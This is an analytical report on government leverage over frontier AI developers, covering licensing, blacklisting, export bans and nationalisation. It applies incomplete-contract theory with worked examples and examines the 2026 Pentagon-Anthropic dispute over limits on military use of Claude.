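# Government leverage over frontier AI developers through licensing and nationalisation, and how developers respond

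## What governments and AI developers can do to each other

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability then available. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who has worked for a few years on the technical side of such a company, counts only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Government leverage is a state's ability to make these developers accept demands they would otherwise refuse. A government can withhold something the company needs, such as a contract or a permit, or take something the company has, including the company itself. Developers also have leverage, because governments want the best models and private companies make them. In 2026 the United States blacklisted Anthropic in one dispute and suspended foreign access to its two newest models in another, which made the limits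 of each side's power a practical question.

### What a frontier developer consists of

The fullest public accounts of such a company come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, so the figures below are Anthropic's. Google's would look different because it designs its own chips and runs its own cloud.

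Anthropic sells access to its Claude family of models. A model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run it. Anthropic owns the weights but rents most of the hardware. It pays for cloud services, data-centre space and leased equipment, as Daily Sabah reported in *Anthropic's IPO*, and it uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Amazon and Google hold shares in Anthropic, and together with Microsoft they also sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest paid for training and research, as Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A government that restricted the supply of chips would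 therefore threaten Anthropic's next model at least as much as its current service.

Anthropic has committed to spend far more than it currently earns. *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (Observer, 2026) put the company's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, some of them running to 2045, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Many of the contracts cannot be cancelled, or require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity. A government could therefore do the company serious harm without seizing anything, by interrupting its sales for long enough. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and investments before its listing, and *Anthropic IPO* (The Business Times) estimated that this sum and the proceeds of the share sale would cover about a quarter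 of the commitments. That is ample for a dispute lasting some months, but far too little if it lasted several years.

No single customer accounts for more than 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, and nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year. Losing any one customer, including a government department, does little direct damage. The workforce is small for a company of this value, at about 5,300 people according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

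These parts differ a good deal in how easily a company can carry them off and how easily a state can take them.

| Component | Can the developer move it? | Can a government take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, code and data | Yes. They are files and easy to copy, though export rules can forbid sending them abroad | Yes, by demanding a copy, which loses value as newer models appear |
| Chips | Slowly, and only with the owner's consent where the developer leases them | Yes, and a rival developer can put them to use |
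| Data centres and power supply | No | Yes, along with the land |
| Staff and their know-how | Yes, if they choose to go | No. A state can restrict visas but cannot compel good work |
| Cloud and lease contracts | The debts follow the company | Indirectly, through pressure on the suppliers |
| Customers | Many buy over the internet and can stay with a supplier that moves | No, but a state can forbid them to buy |

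The row on staff matters most to jhallard. Much of what keeps a developer at the frontier is practical judgment that researchers never write down, and a government cannot confiscate that. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many senior researchers are already rich and care more about the purpose of their work than about another million dollars. In jhallard's imagined escalation, a seized model falls behind its commercial rivals within about three months, so a government that wants the best system needs the company's continued cooperation. But developers are automating their own research, which jhallard notes could weaken this leverage. Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, as Mint reported in *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Writing code is only part of the research,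 and nobody yet knows whether the judgment of the best researchers will be automated too. If it is, a developer will depend on a few executives, whom governments know how to pressure.

### Customer, regulator, gatekeeper, owner, lawmaker

A government deals with a developer in several capacities, often at once, and one of them is as a customer. Anthropic's founders wrote to investors that the company already works with the federal government, many state governments and American allies in areas that include child services, cybersecurity and intelligence collection. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) reproduces the passage. The government and the developer depend on each other. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Fried points out that a military may regard a supplier with the right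 to suspend service in a crisis as an operational weakness, whatever the supplier's ethics.

Governments can also use regulatory powers to demand documents and test products. They control exports and can decide which foreigners may use a model that a domestic company has built. They can also take stakes in companies. The United States took a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and President Trump and other officials have spoken favourably of similar stakes in AI companies, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI.

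A government differs from every other contract partner because it can change the law. A bank that dislikes a clause in its contract with Anthropic can renegotiate, buy elsewhere or go to court, and the court will apply rules that neither party wrote. A state can rewrite the rules by passing a statute, declaring an emergency or using eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use. In the short run these powers are limited, because the Pentagon cannot pass a statute, Congress legislates slowly, and judges review what both of them do. In the litigation over Anthropic's blacklisting, a Californian judge ruled in August 2026 that the administration had retaliated unlawfully, and a divided appeals court upheld a separate designation in September. jhallard's essay leaves the law to others and assumes that the government finds a way when the stakes are high enough, which is too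 strong for the short run. The power to change the law also makes a government's promises less credible, because a developer that makes a concession in return for a promise has little protection if a later law breaks it.

### The levers, from mildest to most severe

1. Loss of a contract. An agency stops buying, or declines to renew. This needs no new legal power and costs the developer the revenue from that one customer.

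2. Blacklisting. The government also tells others to stay away. When the Pentagon did this to Anthropic, defence contractors had to certify that they were not using Claude in their work for the department. The damage can spread to customers who have no such duty and merely want to avoid trouble, and Anthropic warned investors of this in its prospectus. Deccan Chronicle, in *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026), noted that companies give such warnings routinely, so the warning is weak evidence of actual losses. Anthropic has, however, also told investors that its limits on military and surveillance use have cost it revenue.

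3. A release or export ban. The government forbids the company to offer a particular model, either to everyone or to foreigners. Such an order can take effect overnight, and a partial ban may turn into a total one if the developer cannot tell its foreign users from the rest. The government pays too. Export controls push buyers towards other suppliers, as Axios pointed out in *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), with China's restrictions on rare earths as the precedent.

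4. A licence. The developer needs official permission to train, release or operate a model, and the authority can refuse or withdraw it. A ban requires the government to act. Under a licensing rule the government can stop a model by doing nothing, since the company has to wait for an answer.

5. A shareholding. The state acquires part of the company, or a golden share, which carries veto rights over certain decisions whatever its size. Money and control can come apart completely. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters and no claim on profits, while a trust with no economic interest elects most of the board. A government that bought a tenth of the ordinary shares would own a valuable asset and have very little say.

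6. A takeover. The state acquires ownership or control of the whole company, which is nationalisation in the usual sense. Anthropic's value at its offer price in November 2026 was about $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, so a purchase at the market price would be expensive even for the United States.

The order is rough, since a year-long ban on a company's main product would hurt it more than a small government stake, which some owners might welcome. Governments can also combine the middle levers to direct much of what a company does while private investors still own it, which some writers call soft nationalisation.

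Besides using their formal powers, governments can put informal pressure on developers. Anthropic's prospectus lists investigations, selective enforcement, and unfavourable treatment in procurement and in visa decisions affecting its staff, according to the Greek outlet Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which relays reporting by Politico. An official could also press chip suppliers or grid operators to serve a more compliant competitor first. A company would struggle to challenge such pressure in court because it would first have to prove that the pressure occurred. Governments can also make cooperation cheaper through loan guarantees and prepaid contracts, and RUSI suggests that trusted-partner status may be worth more to a developer than the freedom it gives up.

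### What a developer can do in reply

Compliance is the simplest response, and it comes in degrees. In jhallard's scenario, the company delivers the altered model the government demanded but takes twice the normal time, because staff who object stop working late and start documenting everything. A government cannot easily prevent this kind of resistance by issuing orders.

A developer can bargain by offering stronger safeguards or early access to a model instead of what the government first asked for. RUSI argues that without a common industry standard each developer negotiates alone, and that a shared standard would make it politically easier for all of them to refuse. But a developer's competitors gain when it refuses. While Anthropic was in conflict with the Pentagon, OpenAI and Google mostly kept quiet and sought their own agreements with the American security establishment.

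A developer can sue, which may suspend a measure for months even if the developer eventually loses. It can also lobby to try to influence a rule before the rule binds it. For example, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes federal legislation that would govern OpenAI itself.

Reducing dependence takes longer. Anthropic already spreads its work over several kinds of chip, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it plans to set up its own data centres. Some dependence will remain whatever it does. Most of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, and Anthropic told investors that efforts to build enough capacity elsewhere are at an early stage, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

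The remaining responses are ways of leaving a government's reach. A developer can withdraw from a market, which means giving up the revenue there and depriving local users of its models. It can also relocate the company. Anthropic's official headquarters is a mail drop in San Francisco, so the address would be easy to change, but its rented data centres and long contracts would be harder to change. Researchers and investors can also leave one by one for other companies or countries, without any decision by the board.

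A developer's self-restraint is an ambiguous response, because it also makes it easier for a government to argue for state control. Anthropic at first kept Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws, from general release. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a developer which does this has already conceded the central premise behind state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. This slightly overstates the concession, since a company can accept that a release needs control and still dispute that officials should exercise it.

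### Home and host governments

The number of levers a government can use depends on where the company is based. A company's home government is the one whose law it is incorporated under and whose territory holds most of its staff and property. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation with headquarters in San Francisco, so its home government is that of the United States, which can in principle use all six levers. A host government governs a country where the company only sells its products. It can set conditions for entering its market, fine the company for breaking them and, at the extreme, shut it out, though that would also hurt the host country's own citizens and firms. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, empowers the EU's AI Office to demand information from developers and evaluate their models, but gives it no say over whether the US government lets Europeans use those models.

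In June 2026, the American export order cut off European users along with all others. According to Fried, a French government advisory council described the suspension as the arrival of a long-feared "kill switch". Days later, European leaders met President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a G7 summit, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the order.

Some governments fall between the two types. California is home to much of the industry but controls neither exports nor military purchasing. Taiwan is foreign to every American developer, but it has the factories they all rely on, which puts it in a stronger position than control of a market would.

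### Four questions for every case

The disputes differ in their law and their politics, but the same four questions make them comparable.

1. What did the government demand? Permission to use a model in a certain way is a different thing from a veto over its release or a share in the company's profits.

2. What could the government do if the developer refused? A threat counts as credible if the other side believes that the government would carry it out and that it would withstand challenge, in court or elsewhere.

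3. What could each side fall back on without an agreement? This is its outside option. For a government it may be a rival's model; for a developer, its other customers, its cash or another country. Amodei declared on the day of the listing that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure", and the worth of such a vow depends on what the company could live on if it kept it.

4. What happened? A developer sometimes gives way after a threat for reasons that have little to do with the threat, and a government sometimes withdraws an order because it has already got what it wanted, so the terms on which a dispute ended matter more than who announced a victory.

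## What the theory of incomplete contracts predicts

An incomplete contract does not say what happens in every situation. Practically all contracts are incomplete, and a contract for the use of an AI model is more so than most, because nobody can list what a model two generations away will be able to do. Since the 1980s, economists have studied who decides when a contract doesn't cover a situation, and how this affects what each side invests beforehand. They mostly had private companies in mind, but their results yield fairly specific predictions about governments and AI developers.

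Contracts would still have gaps even with better lawyers. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, explains that each further clause costs more to draft than the last and deals with a less important problem, so the parties eventually stop. AI tools make drafting cheaper, but they also make it cheaper to go to court over whatever the contract omits, and Thompson finds the net effect on contracts ambiguous.

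### Who decides what a contract leaves open

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguished the specific rights a contract lists from residual rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract and the law leave unsettled. In their theory, the owner of an asset holds the residual rights over it. Their simplest example is a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. The book sells well and the publisher wants more, but the contract does not mention a second print run. The owner of the press decides whether to print more copies, and can use that control to charge a higher price.

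Suppose an agency has bought access to an AI model and wants to use it for something the contract does not mention. Whether the agency can do so depends on where the model runs. If the developer runs the model on servers it controls, the developer can refuse. If the agency holds a copy on its own machines, it can go ahead and leave the developer to sue, even if the contract is worded identically.

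In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) defined ownership solely as the power to exclude other people from an asset. This gives an owner authority over employees indirectly, because employees who need the asset for their work have a reason to please whoever can exclude them from it. Hart and Moore also separated control from profit, as Anthropic's founders did with their voting share. A party that wants some of another company's profits can get them by contract, and needs ownership only if it wants to make the decisions.

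The same reasoning covers regulation. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, note that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract, and vice versa. A licence is then a contract whose gaps the licensing authority fills. If a statute lets the authority refuse "unsafe" models without defining the word, the authority has residual control over its meaning, within limits the courts accept.

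### How control affects investment

Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, gives the example of a power plant that locates beside a coal mine. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, but the contract doesn't cover it, and low-ash coal costs the mine more to produce. The mine can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal, because the plant would have to pay a great deal to bring coal from elsewhere. Economists call it hold-up when one side demands better terms after the other has made an investment it cannot take back. If the plant's owners expect this, they may build at an equal distance from several mines, which makes every delivery more expensive but leaves them less dependent on any one supplier.

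Grossman and Hart turned this into a model with two dates. At the first date, two managers sign a contract that settles only who owns what. Each then makes an investment that the contract cannot specify, such as the effort of building a good organisation. By the second date, circumstances are clear and the managers can negotiate the decisions they left open. If they fail to agree, each uses the assets he owns as he likes, and what he gets is his outside option. Grossman and Hart assume that bargaining uses no resources and that both managers know the same facts, so they always reach an agreement, and they split the gain from it equally. If V is the total value with a deal, and D₁ and D₂ are what the two managers would get without one, the first manager receives D₁ + (V − D₁ − D₂)/2.

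In this model, ownership affects D₁ and D₂, and therefore how the parties divide the gain, but not how sensibly they decide at the second date. Managers foresee that division when they decide how much to invest at the first date. A manager who expects the other side to capture half of every improvement will make fewer improvements. What would happen without a deal gets half the weight in this investment decision, even though, as Grossman and Hart stress, that outcome "never occurs". For AI developers, this means that a power of seizure can reduce what companies build even if no government ever uses it.

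Giving control to one side strengthens that side's incentive to invest, sometimes too much, and weakens the other's. It therefore makes sense to give control to the side whose investment matters more, or to divide it where both sides' investments matter. Governments invest in these relationships too. An agency that has trained its staff on one model and built its software around it cannot switch quickly, so a developer can also hold up a government.

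Investing becomes less worthwhile when more parties must agree to the deal. In an example from Hart and Moore, a chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on a yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split would give the chef 80, which is less than the cost, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and has no part in the bargaining, so the chef receives 120 and makes the investment. An official who can withhold a permit resembles the skipper in the first case if the permit only serves to give the official a say. If the permit protects the public, the official adds to the total value and the comparison fails.

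Ownership is also worth less when particular people are indispensable. Grossman and Hart describe a client buying a law firm that has one lawyer and no other clients. The purchase may not make it any easier for the client to obtain a special service, because the lawyer can still decline to provide it.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how large these effects can be. A developer chooses an amount of investment, k, which creates value of 10k and costs the developer k²/2. If the two sides fail to agree, the developer can secure a fraction *a* of the value alone, for instance by selling to other customers, and the government can secure a fraction *g*. They split the rest equally. The developer's share of the value is therefore

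a + (1 − a − g)/2 = (1 + a − g)/2.

The developer chooses the investment k that maximises its share of the value, 10k, minus the full cost, k²/2. It therefore invests k = 10 × share. The two sides' joint surplus (value minus cost) is highest at k = 10, where it equals 50, but the developer would invest that much only if it kept all of the value.

| Situation | a | g | Developer's share | k | Surplus | Developer's gain after costs | Government's gain |
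|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong developer | 0.8 | 0 | 0.90 | 9 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 9 |
| Revocable licence | 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 6 | 42 | 18 | 24 |
| Licence with an exit route | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 46.875 | 28.125 | 18.75 |
| Seizure that preserves half the value | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 21.875 | 3.125 | 18.75 |

Compared with the case of a strong developer, a revocable licence reduces the surplus by about 15 per cent, and the threat of seizure reduces it by more than half. An exit route restores most of the surplus lost under the licence, even though the developer never leaves.

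The government has good reason to prefer the licence to facing a strong developer, because the licence raises its gain from 9 to 24. A government that can seize the company gets three quarters of the value, but the total value is so small that it ends up with only 18.75, less than under the licence. The government's gain is 100 × *s* × (1 − *s*), where *s* is the developer's share of the value. This gain peaks at 25, when the developer keeps half. A government that planned ahead and cared only about its own revenue would therefore stop well short of seizure.

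But the government's preferences change once the developer has invested. Suppose the developer expects the terms of the top row and builds k = 9, and the government then unexpectedly acquires the power of seizure in the bottom row. The investment is already worth 90, so the government now receives 67.5 instead of 9, and the developer recovers 22.5 of the 40.5 it spent.

So far the example includes only the two parties' gains. Suppose that each unit of investment also causes harm of 4 to other people, for instance through misuse of the model, and that neither party considers this when bargaining. The best k falls from 10 to 6, which happens to be the level the revocable licence produces. After subtracting the harm, the surplus is 18 under that licence, 16.875 under the licence with an exit route, 13.5 with the strong developer and 11.875 under seizure. In this example, the strong developer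 is best if the harm is below 1.75 per unit, the licence with an exit route between 1.75 and 3.25, the plain revocable licence between 3.25 and 5.75, and seizure above that. Hart and Moore accept that "holdups may be good, not bad" where people would otherwise invest too much, although they had in mind people who overinvest to improve their bargaining position.

This example does not justify revocable licences in general. It treats investment as a single quantity, but a developer that fears hold-up may cut its spending on safety research along with its other spending. A charge of 4 per unit on a developer that kept all the value would also reduce k to 6, and if the charge fell when the harm did, it would give the developer a reason to make its models less harmful. However, someone would have to measure the harm, and nobody can yet do that with much confidence for frontier models.

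### When one of the parties is a state

Grossman and Hart set aside the case of a state by defining an owner as having every right over an asset except those that the owner has given away or that a government or someone else has taken by force. Hart and Moore likewise assume that once the parties agree on a division of control, it holds. Applying their theory to a government and an AI developer is therefore an inference, and it requires one large adjustment because a state can change who has residual control after the developer has invested.

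The economist Raymond Vernon described the consequences for mining and oil companies in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called them the obsolescing bargain. A government that wants a foreign company to open a mine offers generous terms, because the company can still go elsewhere and nobody knows how much ore there is. Once the company has dug the mine and found the ore, it can't move either of them elsewhere, and the government asks for higher taxes or part of the ownership. A data centre is in much the same position as the mine, but a model soon goes out of date, so the government still needs the company to train the next one.

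Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall, in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (1994), worked out which agreements can last when no court can stop the government from seizing an investment. An agreement lasts only if the government always prefers to keep it. In their model, the company invests too little at first and more over time, while the government receives its benefits late, so it always has something to lose by seizing the company.

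Repeating the worked example every year gives a rough idea of when the government would keep to the licence. Under the revocable licence it receives 24 a year. If it unexpectedly seizes the company after the developer has invested, it receives 45 that year. From then on the developer expects seizure and invests little, and the government receives 18.75 a year. Seizure therefore gains the government 21 once and loses it 5.25 in every later year, so the licence survives if the government values each year at more than 80 per cent of the one before. A government that faces an emergency, or expects to lose the next election, may well value the future less than that. Under the strong developer's terms, even the most patient government would seize the company, because the 9 a year it receives is less than it would get from a developer that expects seizure. Only the prospect that the company would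 stop investing altogether could protect such terms, so a developer that negotiates a very favourable deal may make it less secure.

Hart and colleagues study what happens to incentives after a takeover by comparing a prison run by a private contractor with one run by a public employee. Either manager can look for ways to improve quality and ways to cut costs, and the cost cuts reduce quality in ways the contract does not cover. The private contractor can cut costs without permission and keeps the whole saving. To be paid for a quality improvement, it must reach an agreement with the government, and with equal bargaining power it keeps half the gain. The public employee needs permission for both kinds of change. The government can also carry out part of the employee's idea with a replacement, so the employee can bargain only over the rest. If half of the idea's value depends on the employee,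 the employee receives a quarter of that value, the same share the developer receives under seizure in the worked example.

Public ownership weakens the incentive to innovate, but it also weakens the incentive to skimp on quality. Hart and colleagues find the case for it strongest where cost-cutting damages quality most. A frontier developer could cut costs by shortening the safety tests before a release, much as a private prison could by hiring cheaper guards. Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut never destroys more value than it saves. That assumption is doubtful for a company that might release a dangerous model, and dropping it strengthens their argument for public control. But this would be an argument for public control of the testing, which a government can take over without taking over the company.

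A government that wants developers to invest would like to promise restraint. According to Grossman and Hart, an owner cannot commit to intervening only when it is useful, because residual rights are by definition those that nobody could specify in advance. But a government can narrow its residual rights by specifying more in advance. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, study a private version of the problem, in which an online platform can block software agents that act for its users. They propose a certification scheme that gives protected access to agents that meet verifiable requirements and lets the platform refuse all others. In their simulations, which they describe as illustrative, this works better than giving full control to either the platform or the user. A licence with fixed, checkable conditions would similarly limit the authority's discretion over a developer that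 met them. It would raise *a* in the worked example for as long as the law that created it remained in force.

### When a developer accepts a demand

Grossman and Hart say little about when a party gives in to a particular threat, since in their model the parties always settle. A simple comparison of expected costs fills the gap. A developer accepts a demand when

cost of accepting < p × L,

where L is the loss if the government carries out its threat and p is the probability that it does so and that the measure stands. A threat can fail in two ways, so p is itself a product. If there is an even chance that an agency will act, and a 40 per cent chance that the measure would survive in court, p is 0.2. A threat to inflict a loss of $400 million is then worth $80 million to avoid, and the developer accepts a demand that costs it $50 million. If lawyers put the chance in court at 20 per cent,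 the threat is worth only $40 million and the developer refuses.

This version omits two factors, one that makes the developer more likely to accept and one that makes it less likely. A measure that eventually fails in court can still do damage while the case is pending. If the developer in the example would lose $60 million before a judge stopped the measure, the threat's expected cost is $64 million even with the measure's lower chance of surviving in court (0.5 × (0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 60)), and the developer accepts after all. An unlawful threat can therefore work if the courts are slow enough. But accepting may only reduce the risk, because the agency may keep the same power and use it next year for something else. If the threat's expected cost is $80 million, a concession that halves the risk is worth $40 million, and a developer that would have paid $50 million to remove the risk entirely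 will refuse.

A company that accepts the government's demands can lose money, staff who resign over the decision, and customers who stop trusting it. It can also face demands from other agencies and governments once they see that it has yielded.

### Predictions to check against the cases

The theory and the acceptance rule together lead to six predictions.

1. Governments press hardest where contracts and statutes are silent. On a point that the text settles, the party in the right can go to court, and both sides know it. If governments instead mostly reopened settled points, their power to change the law would matter more than the gaps.

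2. Sunk and immobile assets weaken a developer. A state should offer its best terms before the company builds a data centre and make its heaviest demands afterwards. Long leases that a company cannot cancel, such as Anthropic's, tie it down in much the same way.

3. Developers accept narrow, checkable demands before they accept open-ended discretion. They can estimate the cost of sharing certain test results or of giving an agency a model two weeks early. They cannot estimate the cost of a promise to do whatever an official later thinks necessary, and such a promise leaves the threat in place. This predicts that a developer may accept an expensive but definite obligation and fight a vague one that looks cheaper on paper.

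4. A threat of takeover is weak if the staff can leave. In the worked example, a company that is worth nothing without the cooperation of its staff has g = 0, which reduces the government's share from 75 to 50 per cent. Buildings and chips would keep some value for a government in any case, so the threat is never empty.

5. A credible possibility of exit improves the terms for a developer that stays. The important word is credible. An announcement that a company might leave should have no effect if everybody knows that it would lose more by going than by accepting.

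6. Expected hold-up changes investment. It can reduce the amount, and it can also change the form, as when the power plant builds between several mines. A developer that fears its government should prefer assets it can move, several suppliers and customers in many countries.

The last prediction is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe an investment that a company decided against. Total spending is a poor guide, since Anthropic's very large purchase commitments might mean that it expects little hold-up, that it signed before it saw the risk, or that it fears falling behind competitors more than any government. Spreading work over several kinds of chip fits the prediction, but a company would also do that to get lower prices.

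### How far to trust the theory

The evidence for the theory comes from private business, where neither party could rewrite the law as a government can. Grossman and Hart studied American insurance, where either the agent or the insurance company owns the list of clients. They expected agents to own the list where renewals depend heavily on the agent's effort. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 per cent of premiums for property and casualty insurance, which customers renew often, and about 12 per cent for life insurance, which customers tend to keep. These figures fit the prediction, but they also fit other explanations, one of which Grossman and Hart dispute at some length. Hart cites later studies by Baker and Hubbard and by Woodruff as evidence that ownership affects investments that contracts cannot specify.

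Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised the best-known theoretical objection in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). The managers in these models foresee their future gains well enough to decide how much to invest, yet supposedly cannot write a contract about the events that produce those gains. Maskin and Tirole showed that, under certain conditions, the parties do not need to describe the events in advance. They can agree on a procedure in which each side later reports what has happened and what it is worth, with penalties that make it in each side's interest to report honestly. If such procedures work, being unable to describe the future does not by itself make contracts less effective, and the argument that ownership matters needs another basis. Grossman and Hart partly anticipated this objection in a long footnote, where they imagine so many possible situations that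 a manager can judge what a typical one is worth but cannot practically write a clause for each.

Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, published the same year, that the penalties work only if the parties can bind themselves not to renegotiate. If a penalty would leave both parties worse off, they will prefer to set it aside, and because they know this in advance, the penalty does not deter them. In a sufficiently complex setting, such a contract then does little better than no contract. This reply is convincing where one party is a state, whether or not it holds for private companies. Few governments would let a company's report trigger a penalty against them, and a government that disliked the result could change the rules.

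A more practical weakness is that nobody in the basic model ever carries out a threat, because the parties know the same facts, bargain at no cost and so always find a deal that suits them both. But the United States did blacklist Anthropic. The two sides may have had different expectations of what a court would decide or how much the other would tolerate. Companies and governments also find it hard to compensate each other. A company can't lawfully pay officials to drop a demand, and even a payment to the treasury might look like a bribe. Hart describes work by Aghion and Bolton in which bargaining fails to produce the best decision because one party has no money to offer, and a legal ban on paying would have a similar effect. The theory therefore probably predicts the terms on which disputes end better than how often they break out.

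Governments also have motives that aren't financial. Hart and colleagues begin with a politician who perfectly represents the public, and add corruption and patronage only later. A real administration may punish a company to please its supporters or frighten other companies, even when this considerably harms the public. Officials can also be more timid than the government's financial interest would suggest, if they expect to be blamed for switching off a product that millions of people use. An estimate of p based only on that financial interest could therefore be too high or too low.

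Grossman and Hart treat the relationship as a single event but note that repetition may change the incentives. In repeated dealings, both sides have reputations to protect. A government that breaks its word to one developer gives the others reason to distrust it, so it has an incentive to keep its word. But if it withdraws a threat, developers may doubt its next one, and a developer that gives in may invite further demands. Either side may therefore fight hard over a demand that looks trivial, which will seem irrational to an outsider who sees only the immediate stakes.

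Finally, the government may change during the life of an investment, and even an administration that intends to keep its promise cannot bind the next one. Courts, compensation rules and damages clauses reduce the risk that a later government will break the promise, but do not remove it. Suppose each election brings a one-in-three chance that the winner withdraws a data centre's permit. If the data centre must operate through three elections to pay for itself, it has about a 30 per cent chance of keeping the permit that long.

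## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on the American military's use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government excluded it from defence work. As far as is publicly known, the laws it used had previously been applied to only one company, a Swiss firm with reported Russian ties. Throughout the dispute the government was mainly a customer, though it had powers that ordinary customers lack. Anthropic has since won one lawsuit over its exclusion and lost another.

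### From the contract to the ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. *Military AI Policy by Contract*, by the procurement lawyer Tillipman (2026), classes it as an "other transaction", which falls outside the main rulebook for federal contracts. The parties have only the rights and dispute procedures they negotiate. Claude also reached the military through the contractor Palantir's Maven Smart System, which runs on classified networks.

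Anthropic loosened its usual terms for this work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the summary of the later court opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon agreed to both. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy. Within 180 days, every Pentagon contract for AI services had to permit "any lawful use", which meant removing any restriction stricter than the law. The memorandum also directed the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards, such as a model's trained refusals, as well as contract terms.

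The Pentagon reopened a point that it had settled in its contract with Anthropic six months earlier. This appears to contradict the theory of incomplete contracts, which predicts that governments press hardest on matters a contract does not cover, but a prohibition still leaves open who decides whether a particular operation breaches it. Before the designation, Anthropic had told the Pentagon that one potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Whoever makes that judgment has residual control, and an "any lawful use" clause gives that control to the government.

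Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until Friday the 27th to accept. He threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, if it refused. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On the 27th President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could compromise government systems. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, though the military would keep using Claude for up to six months while it changed suppliers. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces were using Claude in strikes on Iran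 within hours of the ban.

### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon a few hours after the designation. It said that the contract set limits on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, and that it had more guardrails than Anthropic's. The published wording complicates these claims. The table compares what is public about the three companies' terms.

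| | What Anthropic wanted to keep | What OpenAI accepted | What xAI accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Military use with two prohibitions | Any lawful use, with references to existing laws and Pentagon policies | The Pentagon's terms for classified work |
| Domestic surveillance | A ban on mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | Not public |
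| Autonomous weapons | A ban on fully autonomous weapons | Limits set by Pentagon policy | Not public |
| Who interprets the limits | Anthropic | The Pentagon, at least at first | Not public |
| Technical control | Anthropic trains the model and can supply updates | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, with its own filters and security-cleared staff | Not public |

Anthropic and OpenAI named much the same dangers. The important difference, shown in the fourth row, is that Anthropic wanted to enforce its limits itself, whereas OpenAI tied its limits to laws that the government interprets. OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws "as they exist today", so that a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. Outsiders cannot check how that works without the full contract. Tillipman also questions the word "intentionally". If an analyst runs a broad search that happens to produce information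 about particular Americans, the Pentagon could argue that it never intended to monitor them.

The surveillance clause was not in the terms OpenAI first announced. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published it on 2 March. By then, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott had helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. Altman admitted that the original deal, negotiated in a few days, was "rushed". The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. Employees and customers thus won OpenAI a concession within days, though a less firm one than Anthropic had asked for.

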